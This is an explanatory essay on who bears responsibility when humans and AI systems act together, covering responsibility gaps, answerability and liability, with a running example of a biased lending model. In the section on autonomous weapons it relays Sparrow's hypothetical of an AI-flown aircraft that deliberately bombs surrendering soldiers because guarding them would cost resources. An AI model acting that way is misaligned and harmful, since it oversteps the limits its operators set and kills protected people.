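# Who is responsible when a human and an AI system act together

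## How people and machines act together, and what responsibility means

A human and an AI system act jointly when both shape one outcome and each depends on what the other does. For example, a driver watches the road while the car steers, or a clerk settles insurance claims that a model has ranked. When joint action causes harm, it is harder than usual to say who is responsible, because people ordinarily start by asking who did it. Here the person did part of it, and often nobody can say how much. Philosophers, engineers, psychologists and lawyers have all written about this problem, and they disagree about its implications.

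*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that pairs an AI model with a human loan officer. An internal audit finds that the pair has been systematically rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The officer insists that she followed the workflow, and the vendor replies that its model only "recommended" outcomes. The bank's compliance unit cannot identify a single act that caused the harm.

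Real companies use the imaginary bank's defences in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) covers a suit over the health insurer United's algorithm, nH Predict, which United described as only a guide for physicians. In another suit, the insurer State Farm could save a good deal of money if it can show that the claims were handled by individual human adjudicators using their own discretion, not by one unified algorithm, because the plaintiffs would then have to sue separately instead of as a class.

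### Dividing the work

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split any task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In the bank, software might collect the applicant's income and credit history, and the model might use them to estimate the likelihood of default. The model then recommends refusal, the officer confirms, and software sends the letter. The officer takes part only in the decision stage, where she works with what the two earlier stages produced. Parasuraman and his colleagues also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An officer who used to interview applicants now reviews scores, which is a different job and open to different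 mistakes.

Engineers distinguish shared control from supervisory control. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, describe shared control as human and computer jointly making decisions or control actions. Under supervisory control, the human sets high-level goals, monitors the system and intervenes only if necessary. The bank could run the same software either way. If the officer and the model both assess every file, control is shared, and she contributes to each refusal. If the model handles files on its own while she watches for unusual ones, she is a supervisor, and she contributes to most refusals only by not stopping them.

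Some engineers would not call the lending model shared control. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) reserve the term for a human and a robot acting at the same time on a task that changes as they act, such as a driver and a car both turning one steering wheel. They exclude decision-support systems, which help a person perceive a situation but do not act on it. But their point that the joint result can differ from what either party would have produced alone also applies to lending. The officer may refuse a loan that she would not have refused without the model, even though the model's score did not settle the decision by itself.

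### Why the contributions blur

Part of the difficulty is that the system selects what the operator sees. Douer and Meyer ask what responsibility a person has when all the information about an event comes through a machine and the person has no independent source. If the officer's screen shows a score and six fields, and none of them records that the applicant missed payments during a hospital stay, the officer cannot take the stay into account. Judges in several US states have worked in a similar position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts a 2016 investigation of about 7,000 defendants' risk scores, which courts used in sentencing and parole. The investigators reported racial bias. Their other finding, which is relevant here whether or not they were right about bias, was that judges did not fully understand how the software calculated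 the scores, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

Operators also adapt to the system they work with. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients. One operator testified that she had grown used to its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, and so failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research, describes a slower change called epistemic drift, in which people gradually adopt the machine's criteria as their own. Ahmed, Anni and Rony base their account of how such risks feed one another on other people's studies, and they say it still needs testing. If drift does happen at the bank, asking the officer for her unaided opinion would not fully separate her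 contribution from the model's, because after thousands of files she may read an application much as the model scores it.

The refusal letter shows none of this. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) examines loan decisions in which a model flags its own prediction as uncertain and a human lender then accepts the prediction. The lender may have used extra knowledge of the applicant to confirm it, or may have accepted it without checking, and the outcome is the same. Disagreement isn't a clearer sign of good judgment, because a lender can also overrule a favourable prediction, and such overrides may disproportionately affect protected groups. The bank's audit result is therefore consistent with a biased model that the officer never questioned, a fair model that she overruled too often, or a mixture of the two.

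Statistics can show that loan officers matter. A World Bank blog post on US mortgages reports that the individual officer helps to explain who gets rejected and what interest rate approved applicants pay, after controls for borrower, loan, lender, county and month. Minority applicants were 1.6% less likely to be rejected when a minority officer handled the file. These are averages over many loans, so they don't show who decided any particular one.

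Better records would help with the particular case, up to a point. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, discusses reviewers of scientific papers who submit criticisms that a model wrote. A log can show where a criticism came from. It cannot show whether the reviewer assessed it, agreed with it and could defend it, and for Ye that is what accountability depends on. A log of the officer's clicks would have the same limit. (Whether anyone can put a number on the human's share is a separate question, which engineers have tried to answer.)

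### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart invented a story about a drunken sea captain to show that "responsible" has several senses. As *Hart on Responsibility* retells it, the captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, got drunk every night of the voyage, and was responsible for the loss of the ship. The first "responsible" means that he had a duty, and the second means that he caused the loss. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's scheme to AI and uses four senses of responsibility: causal, role, legal and moral.

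Causal responsibility concerns what brought the outcome about. Porter and colleagues treat it as a threshold, which an actor crosses by being *a* cause, however minor. An actor passes their test if its conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together enough to produce the result. If the bank sends no refusal until an officer confirms it, the low score, the bank's cut-off and her click are together enough to produce a refusal, but the score and cut-off alone are not. She is therefore a cause of every refusal she confirms, and by the same test so is the model. Douer and Meyer instead measure how much the human's actions in fact shaped the outcome. If she would have confirmed whatever the model recommended, her share by their measure is close to nothing, even though she is a cause of every refusal.

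Role responsibility is the set of duties that come with a position. The officer's formal duties may be extensive. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a bank in which a loan officer or risk manager reviews the model's recommendations, considers exceptional circumstances such as a recent job change, overrides the model where needed, and can suspend it if they find systemic bias. Porter and colleagues add criteria for whether a role is reasonable to assign. Among other things, it should be clear, achievable with the available support, and compatible with the person's other duties. If a bank tells its officer to examine every file carefully but also to process more files a day than anyone could read, her role fails the last two criteria.

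Douer and Meyer point out several ways a person's duties can exceed their influence. The bank may hold the officer accountable for fair lending but require a manager to approve each override. It may let her override freely but give her a model too opaque for her to judge when she should. Even if she has the authority and understands the model, she may seldom change who gets a loan, because cases where her intervention would matter rarely come up. Some writers call an operator who takes the blame in such a position a "moral crumple zone."

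To be morally responsible for something is to deserve praise or blame for it. Most accounts require enough influence over the outcome, called the control condition, and enough knowledge of what might happen, called the epistemic condition. Antony Duff illustrates both in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) with a visitor who breaks a Ming vase. If a child charged down the hall and knocked him into it, he lacked control. If someone had just put the vase behind the door he opened, he lacked knowledge. In both cases he helped cause the breakage but is not to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists freedom to choose as a third condition. This would cover an officer who could override an AI model but expected to lose her job if she did, though many authors treat her situation as a question of control.

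For the loan officer, the control condition depends on whether she could have stopped the refusals and how much doing so would have harmed her. The epistemic condition is harder to apply because she saw one file at a time, and the discrimination was a pattern across files that auditors found only by putting them together. But ignorance excuses only a person who could not reasonably have been expected to know. If the bank had trained her to watch for such patterns, or if colleagues had complained of one, her ignorance would be a much weaker excuse.

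Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how operators perceive the conditions for responsibility. They had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system greyed out up to five as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. The last situation ended in a crash whatever the participant did. Participants with one option felt less responsible than the others, and also felt that they had caused less and known less. Those with two, four or six options gave much the same answers. Participants in every group could also reject all the actions, but almost nobody did. They were novices in a simulation, and the study measured how responsible they felt, not how responsible they were. Still, a loan officer whose screen offers only a "confirm" button is in roughly the same position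 as the participants with one option, even if there is a way to refuse somewhere in the menus.

Answerability is a weaker notion than blame. A person is answerable if others can properly ask her to explain and justify what happened, whether or not she deserves blame. In Duff's example, someone drives into your parked car. You may demand an explanation at once, but you should wait for it before blaming him, because he may have swerved to miss a child. If he offers an excuse or justification like that, he admits that the act was his, which he would not do by saying that somebody else was driving. The two defences at the bank differ in the same way. When the officer says "I followed the workflow", she concedes that she refused the applicants and offers a reason not to blame her, while the vendor that says "the model only recommended" denies that it refused anybody.

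Legal responsibility means liability to a legal sanction, such as an order to pay compensation or a criminal penalty, and it can be narrower or wider than moral responsibility. In English law, Duff notes, someone who breaks a vase through carelessness may deserve blame but has not committed criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness. But a man found drunk on a highway commits an offence even if police officers carried him there. The person closest to a decision may also escape liability. The trade magazine Global Finance reports that when an algorithm breaks US fair-lending law, regulators sue or fine the lender, not the AI company. It mentions no penalty for the loan officer, though her colleagues may still blame her.

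### Who else is in the chain

The vendor is the provider, which supplies the AI system, and the bank is the deployer, which uses it in its own work. Inside the bank, managers choose the cut-off score, the daily quota and the rule for overrides. Regulators decide what a lender must check and what it must be able to show afterwards. Porter and colleagues would say that any of these could be responsible, as could the provider's data scientists, designers and safety engineers. They include the model only as a cause and a performer of tasks. No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and they think it is not a moral agent either, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. That is the dominant view among philosophers, though some disagree.

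A court may treat a software provider as more than a toolmaker. Job applicants have sued the software company Workday, alleging that its hiring tools discriminate. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), the court let claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, since its tools plausibly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. The ruling was not a finding that Workday had discriminated.

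With this many contributors, finding the responsible individual is difficult even when the facts are known, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The Therac-25 overdoses resulted from software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. The researchers who reconstructed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person, because each failing might have been harmless without the others. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes a further complication in machine learning. Training merges many people's judgments into one set of weights, so a flaw in one source, such as a skewed guideline for ranking answers, affects the model everywhere it is used. The loan officer's bank and several others could be turning away applicants because of a mistake by someone she has never heard of.

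Knowledge and control are divided along the same chain. The vendor's engineers know how they trained the model but never see an applicant. The officer sees the applicants' files but knows nothing about the training data, and the manager who set her quota may have looked at neither. If none of them had enough knowledge and control to deserve blame, the refusals are an example of what some philosophers call a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions.

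## The view that some harms leave nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He begins with ordinary machines, where responsibility depends on control. A manual describes what a machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns down a house with a normal candle, she is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode and the user had no control over it.

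Machines that learn, Matthias argues, break this arrangement:

1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they had control over it, which for Matthias includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine acts partly on what it has learned since it left the factory, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame the maker or the operator for what it does.
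4. The machine cannot deserve blame either.
5. So nobody does.

Matthias hardly argues for step 4, because his subject is the human side of the relationship.

His clearest example is a vehicle on Mars. In the first version, a technician on Earth steers it by radio, with a 20-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the cost as it does with other accidents. In the second version, the vehicle steers itself. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks like the difficult stretches. When it also falls into a hole, the operator has given no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered after landing.

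Matthias describes programmers giving up control by degrees. Someone who writes a conventional program line by line can inspect every instruction and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numerical weights, so its designer can only test it on examples and infer the rest. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, goes further if the system keeps learning in use. An office lift that adapts to traffic must sometimes try things that turn out badly. One day it may strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour while he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can't remove such errors without also stopping the learning. (If the bank's lending model stopped learning before the bank bought it, only the point about unreadable weights applies to it.)

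Society must then either give up such machines or accept the gap. Matthias thinks giving them up is unrealistic, because simpler programs can't manage tasks like traffic control and medical diagnosis. But he doesn't want to leave the gap open, and calls for a moral and legal way to deal with it. In a later interview with The Irish Times, *Things happen every day for which no one is held responsible* (2023), he said this meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That complaint is about power, and would apply even if the machines were perfectly predictable.

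### Weapons that choose their own targets

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to war and reached a stricter conclusion. He imagines an AI-flown aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI system has not malfunctioned or misread the scene, but may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI system does it.

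The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a weapon that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The army prefers to hold the commanding officer responsible, because she sent the weapon out knowing that it might go wrong, much as an officer who fires long-range artillery knows that some shells will land off target. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for the weapons of his day but not for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders would influence what it does without determining it.

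Sparrow thinks we could hold the machine responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. The suffering would have to be real enough that we would owe the machine compensation if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will ever meet this condition. A machine that did would be a person and one of our soldiers, so sending it to war would no longer spare our soldiers' lives.

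Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act on their own decisions and so escape their commanders' control, but are too young to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that armies should not use the weapons at all. In his view, a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, partly because the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why. An army that simply declared the officer responsible would be treating the officer unjustly.

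The weak point in Sparrow's argument is the idea of "really choosing". He admits that if a weapon's autonomy amounts only to unpredictability, the comparison with artillery may hold, which would make the officer responsible. He thinks autonomy is more than that, but says its nature "must remain somewhat mysterious". Until someone explains what else it involves, a critic can reply that the weapon's choices are one more risk the officer knowingly took.

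### Foreseeing the risk but not the accident

Artillery is also a problem for Matthias's argument, because we can blame someone for taking a careless risk if she knew of the risk or should have known. The officer can foresee that some shells will go astray, even though she can't foresee where they will land. Similarly, the bank could have known that lending models sometimes discriminate, even though it could not have predicted which applicants its model would wrongly refuse.

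In a footnote, Matthias considers a case where we know that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He says that a statistic is no guarantee against errors, and so is no use in deciding who is responsible. This standard is too strict. Nobody who drives a car or prescribes a drug has such a guarantee, and we still blame people who do so carelessly.

One of Matthias's own examples also counts against him. A program checks biopsy images for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it lean towards finding cancer, so it rarely misses a tumour but gives more healthy patients false alarms. Matthias says the programmer is not responsible for these false alarms. But the programmer foresaw them and chose them as the lesser evil, so if he is not to blame, it is because his choice was reasonable and not because he couldn't have known about the harm.

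Under this argument, people can still be blamed for many things they did beforehand, such as releasing a system with too little testing. Matthias accepts, for example, that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling adaptive lifts without warning of their dangers. The argument applies only to harm that happens after everyone has taken reasonable care.

Philosophers disagree about whether that leftover matters. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution, and that society lives with this. They would accept AI on similar terms if it reduced the total risk and kept the risk to each person as low as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that this comes close to assuming the answer, because lawyers are still arguing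 about whether anyone can set standards of reasonable care for AI as we do for bridges. An AI system's behaviour may depend on its manufacturer, its programmers and its users together, which makes such standards hard to set. They add that good standards would make some fair blame possible again. If they are right, part of the gap exists because nobody has written the rules yet, and it should shrink as people write them.

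Matthias's thesis can also be stated more modestly. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility people strongly feel someone should bear and how much we can assign to anyone under the leading theories. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, because nobody can reasonably expect to find a culprit. But a gap can exist even when several people deserve some blame. Da Silva's examples include a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy, yet the courts identified no individual whose fault seemed to match the disaster. The bank's case could be similar. If a manager was slightly careless about quotas and the vendor slightly careless about testing, their combined blame may still look too small for systematic discrimination. I find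 this version easier to defend, but it depends heavily on intuitions about how much blame a harm calls for, which vary from person to person.

### When a person is still in the loop

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about machines that act alone, whereas the loan officer confirms every refusal. Matthias considers having a human expert check the cancer program's diagnoses and take responsibility for them. He dismisses the idea because the program exists for places that have no expert, and if every machine could have an expert controlling it, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". His objection fails for much of AI, which organisations buy to work alongside their staff. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to a legal scholar's defence of autonomous weapons, argues that it fails for armies too. Many states are combining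 people and machines in teams, according to the paper, and a debate about weapons that act alone makes the gap look more inevitable than it is.

Matthias argues more convincingly that supervision can be impossible even with a person present. The machine may have information that the person lacks, or may work too fast, as when software runs sixteen lifts in a 90-floor building. Sparrow's example is a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons marking friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but relies on the icons. Sparrow leaves open whether the pilot is responsible if the icons are wrong. He grants that requiring human approval for every attack would avoid his dilemma for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement, because combat is becoming too fast for human decisions and an enemy can jam the link between weapon and operator.

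When a person is in the loop, the machine's unpredictability is not enough to establish that nobody is to blame. The person must also have been unable to recognise a bad output or to act on it. That may be true of a pilot with two seconds to decide, but it isn't true of a loan officer who has time to telephone the applicant. If the officer has no time because the bank set an impossible quota, she may have an excuse, but the bank does not. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) makes a similar, general claim about armies, attributing any accountability gap to deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not to the technology.

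### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias's position "fatalism". They think he described one of at least four responsibility gaps, and that learning machines are only one of the causes.

| Gap | What is missing | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | Many contributors and an unpredictable, opaque system give each person a valid excuse | A partly automated car has an avoidable crash that no driver, manufacturer, software company or regulator could individually have predicted or prevented |
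| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to each other | Opaque models, long chains of decisions and commercial secrecy | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that she reached with an AI system |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | Discretion moves from caseworkers to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies | Contractors can't or won't explain mistakes in the software that some US states use to allocate welfare benefits |
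| Active responsibility | People who know that they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do it | Unclear professional roles, poor training and pressure from superiors | A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that protecting users' privacy is not her job |

Only the culpability gap bears directly on whether anyone is to blame. The other gaps can exist even when someone is clearly to blame, such as a contractor that hides a known mistake. Da Silva objects to grouping the gaps together because they have different causes and need different remedies. For example, a rule requiring explainable AI might help the public understand official decisions, but there might still be nobody who deserves blame for a bad one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that the gaps are distinct but stress that they are connected, since people who always expect to have an excuse, for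 instance, have less reason to take care. They propose designing for "meaningful human control", which covers the organisation around a system as well as the software.

### Wanting someone to punish

Matthias treats moral blame and legal liability together, but the legal philosopher John Danaher separates them in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016). He argues that the law can fairly easily compensate victims without finding anyone at fault, through strict liability or insurance funds. Punishment is harder because, on the retributive view, people should be punished only if they deserve it.

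Danaher starts from psychology experiments in which people punish those who break a group's norms, even when doing so leaves them worse off, and base the punishment more on what the offender deserves than on what would deter others. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will look for someone to punish. The robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it, and any remaining blame will be divided among a large team. The result is a "retribution gap", in which people want punishment but there is no suitable target. Danaher excludes remotely piloted drones because the people controlling them are to blame in the ordinary way.

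Danaher rejects the charge that building highly autonomous machines is reckless in itself. He argues that we don't make this charge about other useful devices that people misuse, and that it would be unfair to makers who could not reasonably have expected the harm. He claims only that blaming makers will become harder to justify, not that it will never be right.

A believer in retribution can reply that if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody who deserves it has escaped, and there is no gap. Danaher accepts that. The gap he describes is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves. He worries that people who are denied the punishment they want may pick a scapegoat, or lose trust in the courts and take matters into their own hands. He also sees an opportunity for reformers who would like criminal law to aim at reducing harm instead of giving people what they deserve.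 These are predictions about behaviour, so the argument depends on the evidence for them.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Someone could volunteer to take responsibility when nobody else can be blamed. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything an army does. They propose a "blank check", in which a person of high military or political standing accepts responsibility beforehand for whatever the robots do, even if only this agreement connects her to their actions. They present this as an exchange in which she gains the prestige of the office and gives up some of her freedom to events she can't predict. A bank could do the same by requiring its head of lending to accept responsibility for the model's decisions when taking the job.

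Danaher discusses a similar idea, that senior managers should answer for their companies' robots as commanders answer for their troops. He thinks this rule would encourage caution, and that announcing it in advance would make it fairer. But he recalls the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The Allies executed Yamashita for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Many people consider that verdict unjust.

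The philosopher Maximilian Kiener poses a dilemma for Champagne and Tonkens. Blame implies fault, so a commander who was at fault deserves blame whether or not she signed anything, and a signature can't make it appropriate to blame one who wasn't, just as we would have no reason to hate a man merely because he declared himself hateful. The law does sometimes punish without proof of fault, but Kiener notes that it usually does so for minor offences with little stigma, unlike war crimes. Letting commanders decide case by case whether to accept liability would be fairer to them, but the responsibility gap would return whenever one declined.

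Kiener suggests that people should take on answerability instead. Even after the harm, someone who helped to build or use a system can accept a duty to explain what happened, apologise and help prevent a repetition. He compares this to making a promise, which also creates a new duty. A complete outsider could not do it, because victims would find a stranger's apology meaningless or even insulting. Since people might not volunteer, an employer could make answerability a condition of certain jobs. At the bank, the rejected applicants would then have someone who owed them an explanation, and nobody would have to pretend that she was guilty. The culpability gap would remain, and Kiener does not claim to close it.

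### Gaps worth having

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, though nearly everyone in this debate assumes they are bad. His argument concerns choices in which every option violates a real duty. A doctor who can save only one of two patients fails the other whichever she chooses, and she may feel for years that she wronged someone even if she chose well.

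Danaher describes three ways of coping. People can persuade themselves that there was no conflict, which is comfortable but false. They can accept the choice as their own, which is admirable but exposes them to guilt, and to blame from anyone who would have chosen differently. Or they can hand the choice to somebody else, who then carries the burden. Social media companies' content moderators, for instance, look at traumatic material so that users don't have to. A machine could make such a choice without suffering from it. But if we then look for a human to blame for the machine's choice, people bear the burden again, so we get the benefit only if we leave the responsibility gap open.

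He argues that only some gaps are welcome, and that some ways of designing machines make tragic choices more burdensome. A reviewer in the law journal Jotwell, who had previously argued for closing accountability gaps, including those around autonomous weapons, welcomed the article for challenging the assumption that such gaps should be closed.

The argument is most convincing for decisions like rationing ventilators in a pandemic. Even there, someone has to decide how the machine ranks patients, and that may be a tragic choice too, made once for thousands of people. The argument does not apply to the bank's rejection of qualified applicants from a protected group, because the bank could have treated them fairly without wronging anybody else. A choice between two equally qualified applicants might be tragic in Danaher's sense if there were money for only one loan.

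## The view that there are always people to hold responsible

Matthias, Sparrow and Danaher all think a machine can do harm that nobody is to blame for. Their critics disagree for different reasons. Some say whoever puts an unpredictable machine to work is to blame for taking the risk. Kiener says many people owe the victims an answer, whether or not any of them deserves blame. Herman Veluwenkamp and Frank Hindriks, philosophers at the University of Groningen, say the idea of a responsibility gap is self-contradictory, and that the real danger is a machine without good enough control.

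### Blame for taking the risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, imagines a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them. Sparrow would say that the commander had no control over this. Himmelreich replies that she did control whether people in the region faced the risk of such a mistake.

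He supports this with a definition of control. A person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. Both conditions must hold in all relevantly similar situations, not just the actual one. The bombing of those particular soldiers fails this test, because under slightly different conditions the same order might have led the drone to spare them. The risk to the people below passes it, because they are exposed to the drone's mistakes if she sends it and not if she keeps it on the ground.

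Himmelreich sets the epistemic condition aside and claims only that this kind of control partly grounds responsibility, which may amount to answerability and not blame. He also limits the argument to choices in which using the machine carries a risk of harm and not using it carries none. The bank's choice is different because without the model it would rely on loan officers, who also turn people away wrongly. The bank therefore controls only the difference that the model makes. If the model discriminates less than the officers did, it is hard to blame the bank for installing it, even though some of the people the model wrongly refuses would have got a loan from the officers.

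*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, addresses the user's knowledge, which Himmelreich leaves out. In its example, a driver who knows she has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She could not control the car during the seizure, but she is responsible because she knew she might have one and chose to drive. According to the chapter, a commander who uses an autonomous weapon or the owner of a self-driving car is in the same position. Neither can predict the particular accident, but the kinds of accident are few and familiar, and a user who doesn't know about them ought to. The chapter also uses Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers against him. Most people would hold an officer who gave a child a gun responsible for what followed, because he knew he couldn't control it.

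Both examples involve a risk that nobody should take. If medication had prevented the driver's seizures for years and her doctor had cleared her to drive, many people would not blame her for having a seizure, even though she knew one was possible. The chapter's principle is that those who take a risk are responsible for it and may deserve punishment if the harm occurs. Every careful motorist knows that accidents happen, so under this principle any of them might deserve punishment after a crash. The argument from risk-taking therefore works only for careless risks, and Matthias's argument already allows blame for those. It would not justify blaming a bank that ran every test then known on its lending model and missed a pattern that nobody knew to look for. The chapter itself accepts that there may be a gap where nobody could foresee the consequences.

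Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, tries to cover the remaining cases, where nobody seems responsible. Gong assigns responsibility mainly to people who voluntarily did whatever put the situation out of control and expected to benefit personally. At the bank, these might be the executives who handed the files to a model to save money. Gong holds that every apparent gap involves at least one such person. A charity that runs Matthias's cancer program for free looks like a counterexample, unless the satisfaction of helping counts as a personal benefit. It is also unclear why hoping for a benefit should make someone blameworthy for a reasonable risk. Expected benefit seems a better guide to who should have to pay or explain than to who is to blame.

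Other philosophers say that if nobody was at fault, the harm was an accident and there is nothing more to look for. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), put Sebastian Köhler and his co-authors in this group, along with Simpson and Müller. Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), is also more optimistic than Matthias, but he does not seem to deny that gaps exist. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, reads him as accepting that autonomous robots create gaps but denying that we need to worry about them. Champagne objects that a gap we need not worry about makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. If Champagne is right, Königs should perhaps use a word other than "gap", but the objection gives no reason to worry about the harms themselves.

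The handbook chapter gives a more substantial reason not to worry. It argues that two purposes of holding people responsible, preventing a repetition and affirming the victim's dignity, don't require a culprit. A programmer can fix a hiring algorithm that ignores women's cover letters, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier. But the programmer's employer has to want the fix, and the prospect of blame is one reason companies want such fixes.

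### Many people who owe an answer

In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener assumed for the sake of argument that AI creates responsibility gaps, and asked whether people could fill them by volunteering to take responsibility. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he concentrates on cases in which everyone took reasonable care. He now thinks that there were answerable people all along, and that the difficulty is how many there are. He calls this responsibility abundance.

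An eyewitness can describe an accident but isn't answerable for it, because she has nothing to justify. Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

1. She caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

He calls this "strict" answerability because it requires no fault. It is milder than strict liability in law, since a person who shows she took care can escape blame, though she still has a duty to answer.

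Kiener's main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe the special regret of someone whose own action did the harm. Kiener uses it to show that the driver is responsible, because he caused the death and, like all drivers, had a duty to guard against accidents. The child's family can therefore demand that he tell them what happened and assure them that he took care. His answer can be short, but they are entitled to hear it from him even if they already know the facts.

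Many philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker thinks that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and says that the lorry driver is not answerable. Kiener argues that we would find the driver callous if he shrugged and called the death bad luck that had nothing to do with him, and that his indifference would hurt the family again. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner: when we fail to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who fails to take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. For the driver, the next best thing includes answering for the death.

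Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. However, the driver's callousness doesn't by itself establish that he was responsible. A passenger in the lorry who shrugged at the child's death would be callous too, though she caused nothing and had no duty to watch the road.

To apply the idea to AI, Kiener imagines Carol, who designed a self-driving car's software, and Dan, who owns the car. The software speeds up when the sensors indicate a clear road, and it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well on wet roads. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.

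The philosopher Sara Bernstein would hold each person responsible only for the part of the outcome that person caused. Kiener replies that partly causing an outcome is different from causing part of it. If two assassins' bullets together kill a man, and neither would have killed him alone, each assassin has partly caused the whole death. Likewise, Carol and Dan each answer for the whole crash. Adding more people does not reduce what each must answer for, although someone who contributed little may have a weaker duty to answer.

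A person is not answerable for a harm if their mistake did not contribute to it. Suppose a glitch in Dan's settings makes a car speed up and crash. Carol's backup system has a fault that would have made the car speed up if Dan's settings hadn't. Only Dan is answerable for the crash, because the fault in Carol's system had no effect.

A real car has many people in Carol's position. Engineers have a duty to build in fail-safes, testers to try unusual conditions, interface designers to make the car's status clear, regulators to keep the rules up to date, and users to stay alert. If the car crashes, each may have contributed to a harm they were supposed to guard against. Likewise, the loan officer, the manager who set her quota and the vendor's testers could all be answerable for the bank's discriminatory refusals.

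Kiener thinks this abundance creates a dilemma. There are too many people to hold them all to account, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He proposes that people volunteer to take responsibility. Someone who does so gives others permission to hold her answerable, so they don't wrong her by singling her out. His account also helps answer an old objection to volunteering, that nobody can create responsibility just by declaring it, because the volunteer was already answerable before she spoke.

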